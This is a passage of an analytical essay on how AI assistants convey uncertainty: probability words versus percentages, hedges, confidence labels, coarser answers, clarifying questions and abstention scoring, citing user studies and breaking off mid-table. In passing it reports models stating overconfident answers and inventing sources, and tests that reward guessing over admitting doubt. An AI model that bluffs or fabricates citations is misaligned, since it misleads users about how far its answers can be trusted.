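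Neither team tested numbers without words. In 2021, researchers tested them on 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States. They used NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. Each participant could look at the scale and then read one forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, which gave the probability as a word, a range, or both. Participants then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

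When readers saw only words, their median reading was at or very near 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". They told the two apart much better with ranges, and adding the word to the range brought no detectable improvement on any of the three measures of agreement.

The readings of 50% probably exaggerate how little people understand "likely". About 11% of those who saw only a word answered within a point of 50% and gave the same or nearly the same figure as their lowest and highest estimates, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. These people may not connect such words with numbers at all. The forecast also said that it was likely, or unlikely, "that half of these civilians" would survive or die, and "half" may have suggested 50% to readers who had no other number. When the researchers left out everyone who answered about 50%, the medians for both words moved into the official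 ranges. Wintle's volunteers, who had signed up to hear about a research project, put "likely" at 73% to 75% on average. The public as a whole is probably somewhere between these volunteers and the people who read the forecast.

The order of the word and the number also affects how people interpret them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people tended to think of outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of what could happen, as they did with the word alone. When the number came first, that tendency disappeared, and their answers fell about equally above and below the correct one. A developer who wants to use both a word and a number should therefore put the number first.

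### Small risks

Words convey small probabilities especially badly, and small probabilities are common in medicine. Surgeons at the University of Washington asked 296 American adults to estimate the risks of two treatments for appendicitis. They described the risk of one kind of infection after surgery as "3%", "1–5%" or "uncommon". People who read "uncommon" put the risk at 26% on average, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Perceptions of treatment risk vary based on how surgeons communicate risk information* (2021). Single percentages generally produced less disagreement than ranges, and words produced the most.

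"Common" also led people to overestimate risk. The surgeons used it for the risk of diarrhoea from antibiotics, which they gave other participants as "7%" or "5% to 9%". UW Medicine's *Use numbers to explain surgery risk to patients, study says* (2021) reports that most people who saw the word thought the risk was between 39% and 84%. Official definitions don't help patients who have never seen them. According to a summary of research published by the CMA, Canada's medical association, people take "rare" to mean 10% on average, about 100 times what it means on a medicine label.

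Believing that a risk is 10% when it is really 0.1% adds only about 0.01 to the expected Brier score, less than half of what an error of 15 percentage points would add. But that belief could easily persuade someone to refuse a useful drug. For small risks, the ratio between the believed and true probabilities is often a better guide to the harm than the difference.

A user who asks whether a drug damages the liver needs to know how often it does, so the probability is part of the answer, unlike a hedge, which describes the answer's reliability. "Yes, in about 1 in 1,000 people" is still short, and it gives the frequency more precisely than "Yes, but rarely". Medical Economics' *5 ways to help patients understand risk* (2025) similarly advises doctors to say "2 in 100" instead of "rare".

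### How people misread percentages

Numbers can be ambiguous too. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin have studied how people who have no idea how likely something is often answer "50%" to express ignorance rather than a probability. Their research concerned the numbers people give, but someone who uses "50%" this way may well read it this way too. Such a reader would miss useful information in a short answer. When a model is 50% sure that the answer is 1869, it has narrowed dozens of plausible years to one with an even chance of being right. "Even chance it's 1869" may convey this better than "1869, 50% sure", though nobody seems to have compared the two.

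People who understand a percentage can also misread it if they don't know what it is a percentage of. In 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Forecasters mean that it rains on about 3 in 10 days with similar conditions. New York was the only city where most people gave that interpretation. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common interpretation was that it would rain for 30% of the day, followed by rain over 30% of the area.

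Readers can easily mistake what a percentage refers to when an AI answer is very short. If a user asks whether a drug causes drowsiness and the model replies "Yes, 30%", the figure could mean that 30% of patients become drowsy or that the model is 30% sure. Adding a word or two, as in "30% sure" or "30% of patients", prevents the confusion.

Framing can also change how people react to a number. In one of Teigen's examples, a yoghurt that is 25% fat sounds less healthy than one that is 75% fat-free. Likewise, "60% sure" and "40% chance this is wrong" contain the same information, but the second is more of a warning. The Open Notebook's *Fat Chance* (2021), a guide for science writers, adds that people tend to treat fairly unlikely events, such as catching a virus after full vaccination, as impossible.

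The usual objection to numbers is false precision. Budescu and Wallsten proposed that a statement should be only as precise as the speaker's knowledge allows. A speaker who says "73%" about something nobody could calculate may lose credibility. Rounding to the nearest five points mostly avoids this problem and adds only about 0.0002 to the average squared error. A range such as "60–90%" looks more modest, but it takes more room and readers still have to choose a number within it.

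### The cost of disagreement between readers

The formula for expected loss can include differences between readers. Suppose that a phrase leaves readers with beliefs r whose average is m and whose standard deviation is s. Each reader's error has two parts, the gap between the average and the truth, m − p, and her own distance from the average, r − m. When we square the error and average it over readers, the cross term vanishes, because distances above and below the average cancel out. That leaves

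average of (r − p)² = (m − p)² + s²

so that

expected loss = p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + s²

Even if a phrase conveys the right probability on average, disagreement between readers adds s² to the expected loss, where s is the standard deviation of their interpretations. If s is 0.15, or 15 percentage points, disagreement adds 0.0225. Rounding to seven equal levels adds only 0.0017, about a thirteenth as much, and rounding to two levels adds 0.0208, still slightly less than the disagreement does.

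A standard deviation of 0.15 is realistic. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, readers' best estimates had a standard deviation of 13 points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely", which gives losses of 0.017 and 0.044. Those figures appear to combine all four formats, so the spread for words alone was probably wider. The Illinois survey suggests a smaller loss for "likely". The middle half of its readings was 10 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 7 points and a loss of 0.0055 if the readings follow a bell curve. That is still three times the loss from rounding. These studies measured what readers thought a phrase meant, and readers' belief in the answer could vary more or less than that.

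Disagreement on this scale undermines long lists of phrases. In a list with seven equal levels, each level is about 14 percentage points wide. If readings are centred on the right value with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 63% of readers will think of a number outside the intended level, even when the model chooses the correct phrase. Printing the number avoids most of these misreadings and makes the list unnecessary.

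### "Likely", "75%" or both

In writing, "75%" is better than "likely" or "likely (75%)". It is the shortest, at three characters against six and twelve, and people disagree least about single percentages. Adding "likely" doesn't measurably improve understanding, and if the word comes first, it may shift the reader's estimate away from 75%. A developer who is committed to a worded scale should still print the number beside each word, because readers won't look it up.

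"Likely" is easier to justify in speech, where it takes two syllables and "seventy-five per cent" takes six. How much it helps depends on the model's confidence. Suppose listeners take a bare answer as 90% certain and "likely" as 73% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the true chance is 60%, the bare answer adds 0.09 to the expected loss and "likely" adds about 0.04. If the true chance is 75%, both add about 0.023, so the word doesn't help unless listeners also vary in how they interpret bare answers, as they probably do. A voice assistant should therefore hedge only answers it seriously doubts, and give the number when the listener has a decision to make.

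All of this assumes the model's 75% is reliable. If the number is too high, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's often was in Dai and Wang's tests, even a reader who understands it correctly will be too confident. Replacing it with a phrase such as "almost certainly" would convey much the same error more vaguely.

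## How users act on signs of doubt in AI answers

A reader who knows exactly what "75%" means still has to decide what to do with the answer. She can accept it, check it or reject it, and the best choice depends on what a mistake would cost her as well as on her belief r. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs L, that checking costs k, and that checking always reveals the truth. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − r)L, so she should check whenever

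(1 − r)L > k, which means r < 1 − k/L

If an error on a museum label is 20 times as bad as having to check a date, the curator should check any date she is less than 95% sure of. If an error in a quiz among friends is only twice as bad as having to check, a player should check only answers they are less than 50% sure of. A hedge that lowers belief from 90% to 70% changes neither person's behaviour, because the curator would have checked anyway and the quiz player still accepts the answer. A sign of doubt affects what people do only when it moves their belief across their threshold for checking.

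### Appropriate reliance

Researchers use the term appropriate reliance for accepting an AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance.

Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right. Its users can't tell which ones are right, and they accept 90% of all the answers. The developer then adds "I'm not sure, but" to every answer, and users accept only 60%.

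| | Accepted, no hedges | Rejected, no hedges | Accepted, all hedged | Rejected, all hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 72 | 8 | 48 | 32 |
| 20 wrong answers | 18 | 2 | 12 | 8 |

Without hedges, users respond appropriately to 74 answers (72 right and 2 wrong). With hedges on everything, they respond appropriately to only 56 (48 right and 8 wrong). They avoid six more wrong answers but lose the benefit of 24 right ones.

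More generally, if a share p of the answers is right and users accept a share a of all answers regardless, the share they handle appropriately is

pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)a

If an assistant is right more often than wrong, making users more suspicious of all its answers reduces appropriate reliance. It could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, or if users look up the answers they don't accept, so that a needless hedge only takes up their time.

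### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on 404 American adults, who answered eight yes/no medical questions and could check any resources they liked. One group saw no AI answers. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four right and four wrong, which the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

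The first-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the accuracy of participants' own answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Both changes were statistically significant. The impersonal hedges moved the figures in the same direction, to 77.6% and 67.9%, but not significantly.

These results don't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear", because one effect can reach significance and another miss it even when the difference between them is small enough to be chance. Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly and found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. The groups differed significantly only in their willingness to use the system, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. When the researchers compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal hedge significantly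 reduced agreement, from 84.7% to 70.9%. The drop with the first-person hedge, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant.

An exploratory analysis suggests why the two comparisons gave different results. The table shows how often participants agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, as estimated by the researchers' statistical models.

| Group and type of answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong |
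|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

People who saw first-person hedges on some answers also accepted fewer wrong answers that had no hedge. Impersonal hedges seem to have affected only the answers they were attached to. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, whose members more often blamed the question or the available information. People may therefore have taken "I'm not sure" as a comment on the system, which would apply to its other answers too. The researchers did not test this explanation, and each participant saw only a few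 answers of each type.

The hedges in this experiment carried no information about which answers were wrong, because the researchers put them on right and wrong answers alike. If people had only trusted every answer less, their accuracy would not have changed, since with p = 1/2 the formula above gives 50% whatever the acceptance rate. The gain must have come from participants' own knowledge or from checking. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. So an uninformative hedge can still help if it prompts people to look things up.

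This benefit depends on how often the hedged answers are right. In the table, adding a first-person hedge lowers users' agreement with the AI by 3.0 percentage points when the AI is right and by 8.4 points when it is wrong. The loss and gain in accuracy balance when 74% of the hedged answers are right, or 57% for the impersonal hedge. Above those levels, a hedge would make users' answers less accurate on average. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that "I'm not sure" is useful on answers with a serious chance of being wrong and harmful on answers that are right nine times in ten.

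The group without AI answers did best, with 74.2% correct. Nearly everyone in it (92.9%) searched the internet, compared with 19.1% of those who saw unhedged answers. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing abstention, although these participants never saw an AI decline to answer. It supports the idea that people who get no answer will look for one, at least when they are being paid to. But the AI was wrong half the time, so it was easy to do better without it. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, unhedged answers would be more useful than no answers once about 75% of them were right.

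### Putting hedges on the wrong answers

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when hedges do indicate errors. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece ("the pink spiral") and GPT-4.1 tries to pick it from a set of 24 similar ones. The 210 British participants took the describer's role, reading the AI's message after each move and deciding whether to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the wrong piece in nearly two-thirds of these moves.

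| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

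When people saw only the original messages, they accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Adding a description of the chosen piece, which took about five words, cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. Acceptance of right moves did not change.

Hedges placed only on wrong moves cut acceptance of those moves by another 21 points and lowered acceptance of right moves by 5. The researchers placed these hedges by looking up which moves were wrong, which no real product could do. In a more realistic version, the model hedged when its own stated beliefs about the pieces were widely spread. That signal picked out errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Compared with the description alone, these hedges cut acceptance of right moves by 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7. If an assistant were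 right 80% of the time and its users behaved this way, adding such hedges would reduce appropriate reliance from 71% to 58% of answers.

Uninformative hedges helped in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, but nearly uninformative ones did harm in the puzzle experiment. The most likely reason is that the medical participants could look up the answer. The puzzle participants judged recordings, so they couldn't get the AI to explain itself and could only trust a hedge or ignore it. A hedge on a search page with links below it resembles the medical experiment, while one spoken to someone who is driving is closer to the puzzle.

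### Long explanations and short answers

Readers judge an answer partly by its length, which is a poor guide. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants couldn't see the models' internal confidence, which the researchers measured using the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

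The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for participants' estimates. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues call the first difference the discrimination gap and the second the calibration gap. These correspond to resolution and calibration, measured in readers' beliefs instead of the model's wording.

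In another experiment, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") and how much it wrote. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest replies had nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People believed the answers more when the model sounded surer or wrote more, but the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with nine-word replies.

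A short answer therefore avoids one source of false confidence. It also omits the reasons an explanation would give, but those reasons did not measurably help these participants, who mostly lacked expertise in the subjects. An expert might have spotted a bad argument. Some kinds of detail do help non-experts, as the description of the puzzle piece did, because they can compare it with something they already know. Readers who never studied physics cannot do this with a long argument about momentum.

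Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to one-line answers. Every nine-word reply stated a level of confidence, so the results don't cover an answer such as "1869" that states none. The researchers also assigned the confidence wording without regard to the model's actual confidence, which made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones.

To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed substantially. But accuracy did not improve on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answers. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who has no better answer and no way to find one. Participants had agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right only 33% of the time,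 while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

### Confidence labels and scores

A product can also show confidence as a label or percentage beneath the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues studied such labels in *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026), through eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users and an experiment with 5,151 more.

The interviewees all wanted to know how confident the AI was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who reads "85% confident" as "verified" has no reason to check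 the answer. There were only eight interviewees, all under 30, so the interviews show that people interpret confidence in these ways but not how common each interpretation is.

In the survey, 79% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes. Yet asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common ways to check an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the AI's sources.

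In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw no indicator, while others saw a high or low confidence label, a figure of 85% or 30%, source icons, or sources combined with wording such as "Plant experts agree". On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers marked with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked with low confidence 3.62, so participants still tended to think low-confidence answers were more accurate than not. The type of indicator also had small effects on first impressions. Participants trusted answers with confidence labels slightly more than those with percentages.

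When the researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right, the differences between types of indicator disappeared, and people's trust in the chatbot depended almost entirely on whether the answer was correct. A label giving the chance that an answer is wrong is no longer useful once people know that it is wrong, so this result is limited evidence against confidence labels. Labels should be judged by whether they help people before they find out, and over many answers. Warren and colleagues showed each person one answer and measured opinions, not decisions, so participants had little reason to pay attention to the label.

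In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured people's decisions. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong, and displayed the AI's uncertainty in different ways. A single score for the whole answer, the only kind that fits beside a one-line reply, made people less confident in their own final answers but didn't make them agree with the AI more often. Shading individual words by uncertainty increased agreement. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The scores came from the AI's own estimates, and the researchers deliberately kept cases where it was confident and wrong, so the result may be due to inaccurate scores as much as to how they were displayed.

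### Other languages and spoken answers

Most of this research is in English, and people respond to hedges differently in other languages. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o to include a marker of certainty or doubt in its answers. In Japanese, 59% of the markers were weak, such as "I think", compared with about 4% in English, which broadly matches how speakers of the two languages talk. They then showed bilingual people hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

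The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. Japanese speakers hear "I think" often, so they have good reason to read less into it. The extra hedges in Japanese therefore gave users little extra protection. Developers who translate an assistant's hedges word for word can't assume that users will check the answers as much.

Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on plain answers even more than on answers with emphatic markers such as "I'm certain it's". This fits Teigen's finding that adding "certain" can make a plain statement less convincing. An unhedged one-word answer is therefore the riskiest form when the model is wrong.

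Evidence on spoken assistants is scarce. All the experiments described above used text. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) compares speech with text and charts, but it concerns uncertainty in data, not doubt about whether an assistant is right. Checking usually takes more effort for a listener, who has to pick up a phone or walk to a computer. That effort raises k in the formula at the start of this section, which lowers the level of confidence below which checking is worthwhile. A spoken hedge would therefore have to convey more doubt than a written one to have the same effect.

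### Can a model hedge too much?

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system than people who saw none (2.91 against 3.25 out of 5), and one complained that it was "very non-committal". Their reluctance was sensible, because the system was wrong half the time and people who didn't use it gave more accurate answers. A company might still see that reluctance as a reason to hedge less.

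A more serious objection is that people learn to ignore warnings they see constantly. The Japanese results suggest this, although they compare languages and don't follow users over time. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants already suspected that the hedges were there to protect the company from blame. In ordinary conversation, people do seem to notice hedges. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) describes an experiment by Liu and Fox Tree in which listeners were less likely to repeat hedged details but more likely to remember them. Human speakers usually hedge for a reason, though, so people may respond differently to a chatbot that hedges everything without one.

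Needless hedges lead people to reject correct answers, as in the puzzle experiment, or to spend time checking them.

Defenders of hedging reply that these complaints apply to uninformative hedges. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right and hedges ten of the wrong ones and eight of the right ones. Its hedged answers are right 44% of the time and its unhedged ones 88% of the time, so a user has good reason to pay attention to the hedges. If it instead hedges ten of the wrong answers and 40 of the right ones, both kinds are right 80% of the time, and a user loses nothing by ignoring the hedges. Ulmer and colleagues add that consistent communication of uncertainty can build trust, while overconfident errors may destroy it permanently.

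Warren and colleagues found some evidence that confident errors are especially harmful. When participants learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell further if the chatbot had shown high confidence. Part of that larger fall probably occurred because high confidence had raised their trust to begin with. The interviews provided clearer evidence. Interviewees found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable, and one said that high confidence in a wrong answer would probably make him stop using AI.

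The defenders have the better argument. The best evidence for it is the puzzle experiment, in which the same hedging phrases helped when they marked errors and otherwise did harm. Whether a model should hedge therefore depends on how well it can identify its own errors. GPT-4.1 could hardly do so in that experiment, but on Steyvers and colleagues' general knowledge questions the models' internal confidence was a much better guide to their errors. A developer should measure this ability on the questions users ask before turning hedges on.

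Users' approval cannot replace that measurement. Xu, Song and Lee tested high, medium and low levels of verbal uncertainty and found that medium did best on every measure, regardless of how accurate the AI was. Rathi and colleagues cite the study as showing increased trust. A company that chose the wording users trusted most might therefore put "probably" on every answer.

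## Short ways to show doubt without a probability word

A model can show doubt briefly without using a probability word or percentage. It can make its answer less precise, offer two candidates, state an assumption or ask what the user means. It can also name a source, decline to answer, or mark a doubtful answer with punctuation, typography or tone of voice.

An invented question makes these forms easier to compare. A user asks, "When was Thomas Arkell born?" The model knows of two men with that name, a minor landscape painter and an engineer. It puts the chance that the user means the painter at 90%, but it is unsure of the painter's birth year. Its belief about the right answer looks like this:

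| Right answer | Chance |
|---|---|
| 1871 (painter) | 60% |
| 1874 (painter) | 20% |
| Another year in the 1870s (painter) | 8% |
| Another year in the nineteenth century (painter) | 2% |
| 1902 (engineer) | 10% |

If the model is calibrated, its possible replies compare as follows.

| Reply | Words | Chance of being right | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 1 | 60% | A year, with no sign of doubt |
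| The 1870s | 2 | 88% | The decade, and that the exact year is doubtful |
| 1871 or 1874 | 3 | 80% | Two years to check |
| If you mean the painter, 1871 | 6 | 67% if the user does | That there is another Arkell |
| The painter or the engineer? | 5 | No answer yet | That there are two Arkells |
| 1871, according to his obituary | 5 | 60% | Where to check |
| I don't know | 3 | No answer | Only that the model isn't sure enough to answer |
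| 1871? | 1 | 60% | That the year is doubtful, if the reader understands the mark |

### Coarser answers

Replacing "1871" with "the 1870s" raises the chance of being right from 60% to 88%, but the reader gets a decade instead of a year. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness and studied it by asking people to rank estimates by preference.

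In one experiment, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". They knew the correct number was 159, which only the wider range contained, but 90% preferred "140–150".

Yaniv and Foster (1997) discuss this result in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*. They adjust error for claimed precision by dividing the distance between the truth and the middle of the range by the range's width. The narrow range scores 14/10, or 1.4, and the wide one 16/250, or about 0.06, so the wide range is much more accurate on this measure. People evidently gave more weight to the narrow range being informative than to its larger error.

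Yaniv and Foster also point out that an audience can see immediately how informative a forecast is but only learns later whether it was accurate. Similarly, AI users can see that "1871" is more precise than "the 1870s" but may never discover that it is wrong. A company that judges answers by users' first impressions will therefore tend to favour too much precision.

People who give ranges don't treat them as strict limits either. In the 1997 study, 44 students answered 42 general-knowledge questions as if a friend had asked. They chose how precise to be each time, such as giving a century, a decade or a single year for a historical date. Their ranges contained the truth 55% of the time. They would have been right only 5% of the time if they had always chosen the finest scale, so they widened their answers when they were unsure. Their errors were seldom large compared with the width of the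 range, and exceeded ten times the width in only 1.8% of cases. Another group was asked for ranges they were 95% sure of, and only 43% of those contained the truth.

A reader used to human estimates may therefore take "the 1870s" to mean "around then", and not be surprised by 1868. The phrase shows which part of the answer is in doubt better than a hedge can, though it doesn't convey 88% or any other particular probability. Ellinger and Groh (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* that "probably March 10, 1879" leaves the reader wondering whether the day, the month or the year is uncertain.

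### Giving credit for coarser answers

Most tests of factual knowledge accept only one level of detail, so they count "the 1870s" as wrong when the expected answer is "1871". In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) built a test called GRANOLA that accepts several levels. They started with 12,452 questions about people, places and works, and used a language model to add less specific correct answers to each. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, for example, the test accepts "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" or "England".

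The test gives two scores. An answer is accurate if it matches any of the accepted answers. Its informativeness depends on which one it matches:

informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1))

Here i is 1 for the most detailed answer, 2 for the next most detailed, and so on. A wrong answer scores 0. The constant λ sets how quickly the score falls as answers become less detailed. With λ = 0.7, "Westcliff-on-Sea" scores 1, "Essex" about 0.5 and "England" about 0.25.

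Yona, Aharoni and Geva suspected that models answer in more detail than they can get right. When they asked ChatGPT for the birth date of the economist Mark Bils, it gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 on different attempts. The year was right each time, but the day and month were wrong (he was born on 1 December). They propose sampling several answers and using a language model to reduce them to what they have in common, which here is "1958".

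With ordinary answering, Google's PaLM 2-M got half the questions wrong. An instruction allowing "I don't know" and the sampling method each cut that to between 35% and 37%. With the instruction, the model said "I don't know" to about 20% of questions and gave coarse but correct answers to only about 5%. With the sampling method, it abstained on 7% and gave coarse but correct answers to about 20%. It could partly answer many of the questions on which it would otherwise have abstained or erred.

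The gain was especially clear for obscure subjects. As subjects became less well known, the share of exact answers that were right fell steeply, while the share of answers that were right at some level of detail flattened out. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that part of this may be guesswork, because a model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name without knowing anything about the person. Some coarse answers also tell the reader nothing new. For example, the test accepted "a music label" as an answer to which music label represents a singer.

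Later studies have tried to make models choose how much detail to give. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) found that models made fewer factual errors on two sets of short questions when they gave less specific answers, and that a model could be trained to do this. Ellinger and Groh tested four open models on the dates and places of famous people's births and deaths. Ministral 3 3B, one of the smaller models, got 38% of dates right. When the researchers cut its answers back to the year, 75% were right, so more than half of its wrong dates had contained the correct year.

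Ellinger and Groh also replaced the constant λ with a measure based on the width of the answer. For a question about a year, a version of their formula is

credit = log(1000/w) / log(1000)

where w is the width in years. A single year earns 1, a decade 0.67, a century 0.33 and a thousand-year range nothing. A wrong answer loses a point and "I don't know" scores 0. On the Arkell question, "1871" has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, and "the 1870s" has one of 0.88 × 0.67 − 0.12 = 0.47. "The nineteenth century" scores 0.20 again, because its chance of being right is only slightly higher and its credit is much lower.

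### Two candidates

"1871 or 1874" is less likely to be right than "the 1870s" (80% against 88%), but it leaves the reader two years to check instead of ten. Ellinger and Groh recognised that such answers can be useful but did not score them. If we count the pair as two years wide in the formula, its credit is 0.90 and its expected score is 0.52, the highest so far. A test that can't score pairs gives developers no reason to encourage them.

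A pair of answers has the clearest advantage over a range when the plausible answers are far apart. If the only plausible years are 1871 and 1902, the narrowest range containing both spans 32 years, nearly all of them implausible. A pair also works when there is no natural coarser answer. If a user asks which of her colleagues booked a room, "Anna or Ben" is more useful than "someone in sales".

One drawback is that readers may treat the candidates as equally likely. Here the model gives 1871 three times the probability of 1874. A reader who gives each year 40% underestimates 1871 by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to her expected Brier score. That is still less than the 0.09 added when a reader takes a bare "1871" as 90% certain. Putting the likelier year first may help a little, and adding two words, as in "1871, or less likely 1874", removes the problem.

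### Stated assumptions and clarifying questions

Doubt about what a question means needs a different reply from doubt about the facts. If a user asks when someone was born and two people share the name, the answer can state which one it assumes, as in "If you mean the painter, 1871." The one user in ten who meant the engineer can then see that the answer doesn't apply and ask again. A bare "1871" would give that user the wrong man's birth year, and a less precise date wouldn't help either. Sadi and colleagues found that models rarely state such assumptions when a question is incomplete.

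Even if the user means the painter, 1871 has only a 67% chance of being right (0.60/0.90). "1871, if you mean the painter" could hide this, since the user may conclude that the model was unsure only about which Arkell she meant. "Probably 1871, if you mean the painter" expresses both doubts in seven words.

The model could instead ask, "The painter or the engineer?" If the model is certain that the engineer was born in 1902, the eventual answer will be right 70% of the time:

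0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.70

That is ten points better than always answering "1871", but every user has to send a second message. Stating the assumption also reaches 70%, and only one user in ten has to send a second message. "Painter 1871, engineer 1902" reaches 70% too, in four words with no second message. A clarifying question is therefore a poor choice when one meaning is much more likely than the others, or when the model can answer for each in a few words. It is better when there are many possible meanings, or when acting on the wrong one would be harmful, as in "Delete the old file". In a notification or a search summary, the user usually can't reply, so the model has to state its assumption.

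### Sources and dates

Naming a source, as in "1871, according to his obituary", helps the reader check the answer and judge it, since she may know that obituaries often get birth years wrong. Naming the source doesn't change the model's confidence, though finding the year in a retrieved obituary should raise it. But a model working from memory may invent the source as well as the year. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), references to publications have been a prominent source of made-up answers. An invented obituary would make a doubtful year look better supported, so a model should name a source only when it has the text in its context.

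A date also shows doubt about facts that change. Giving a town's population as "48,000 (2021 census)" shows the reader how old the figure is, so she can judge whether the town has grown since. The model doesn't have to estimate the chance that the figure is out of date.

### When to say "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech proposed a scoring rule for deciding when a model should abstain. The instructions to the model state a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's confidence in its answer is c, its expected score for answering is

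c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t = c − t

Answering therefore beats abstaining only when c is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. A model that is 60% sure of 1871 expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. The 2026 version, published in *Nature*, has the correct figure.)

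Most tests in effect set the confidence threshold t at 0, because they score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. On those tests, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will score at least as well as one that admits doubt.

In the Arkell case, abstaining hides the model's better-than-even guess at the year and its 88% confidence in the decade. The reader would get the same three words from a model with 74% confidence in 1871 as from one with no information about Arkell.

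To get around this, Kalai and colleagues suggest "behavioral calibration", in which the model should give the most useful response that meets a confidence threshold, t. It then needs to say "I don't know" only when no informative answer meets that threshold.

| Threshold | Most precise reply that reaches it |
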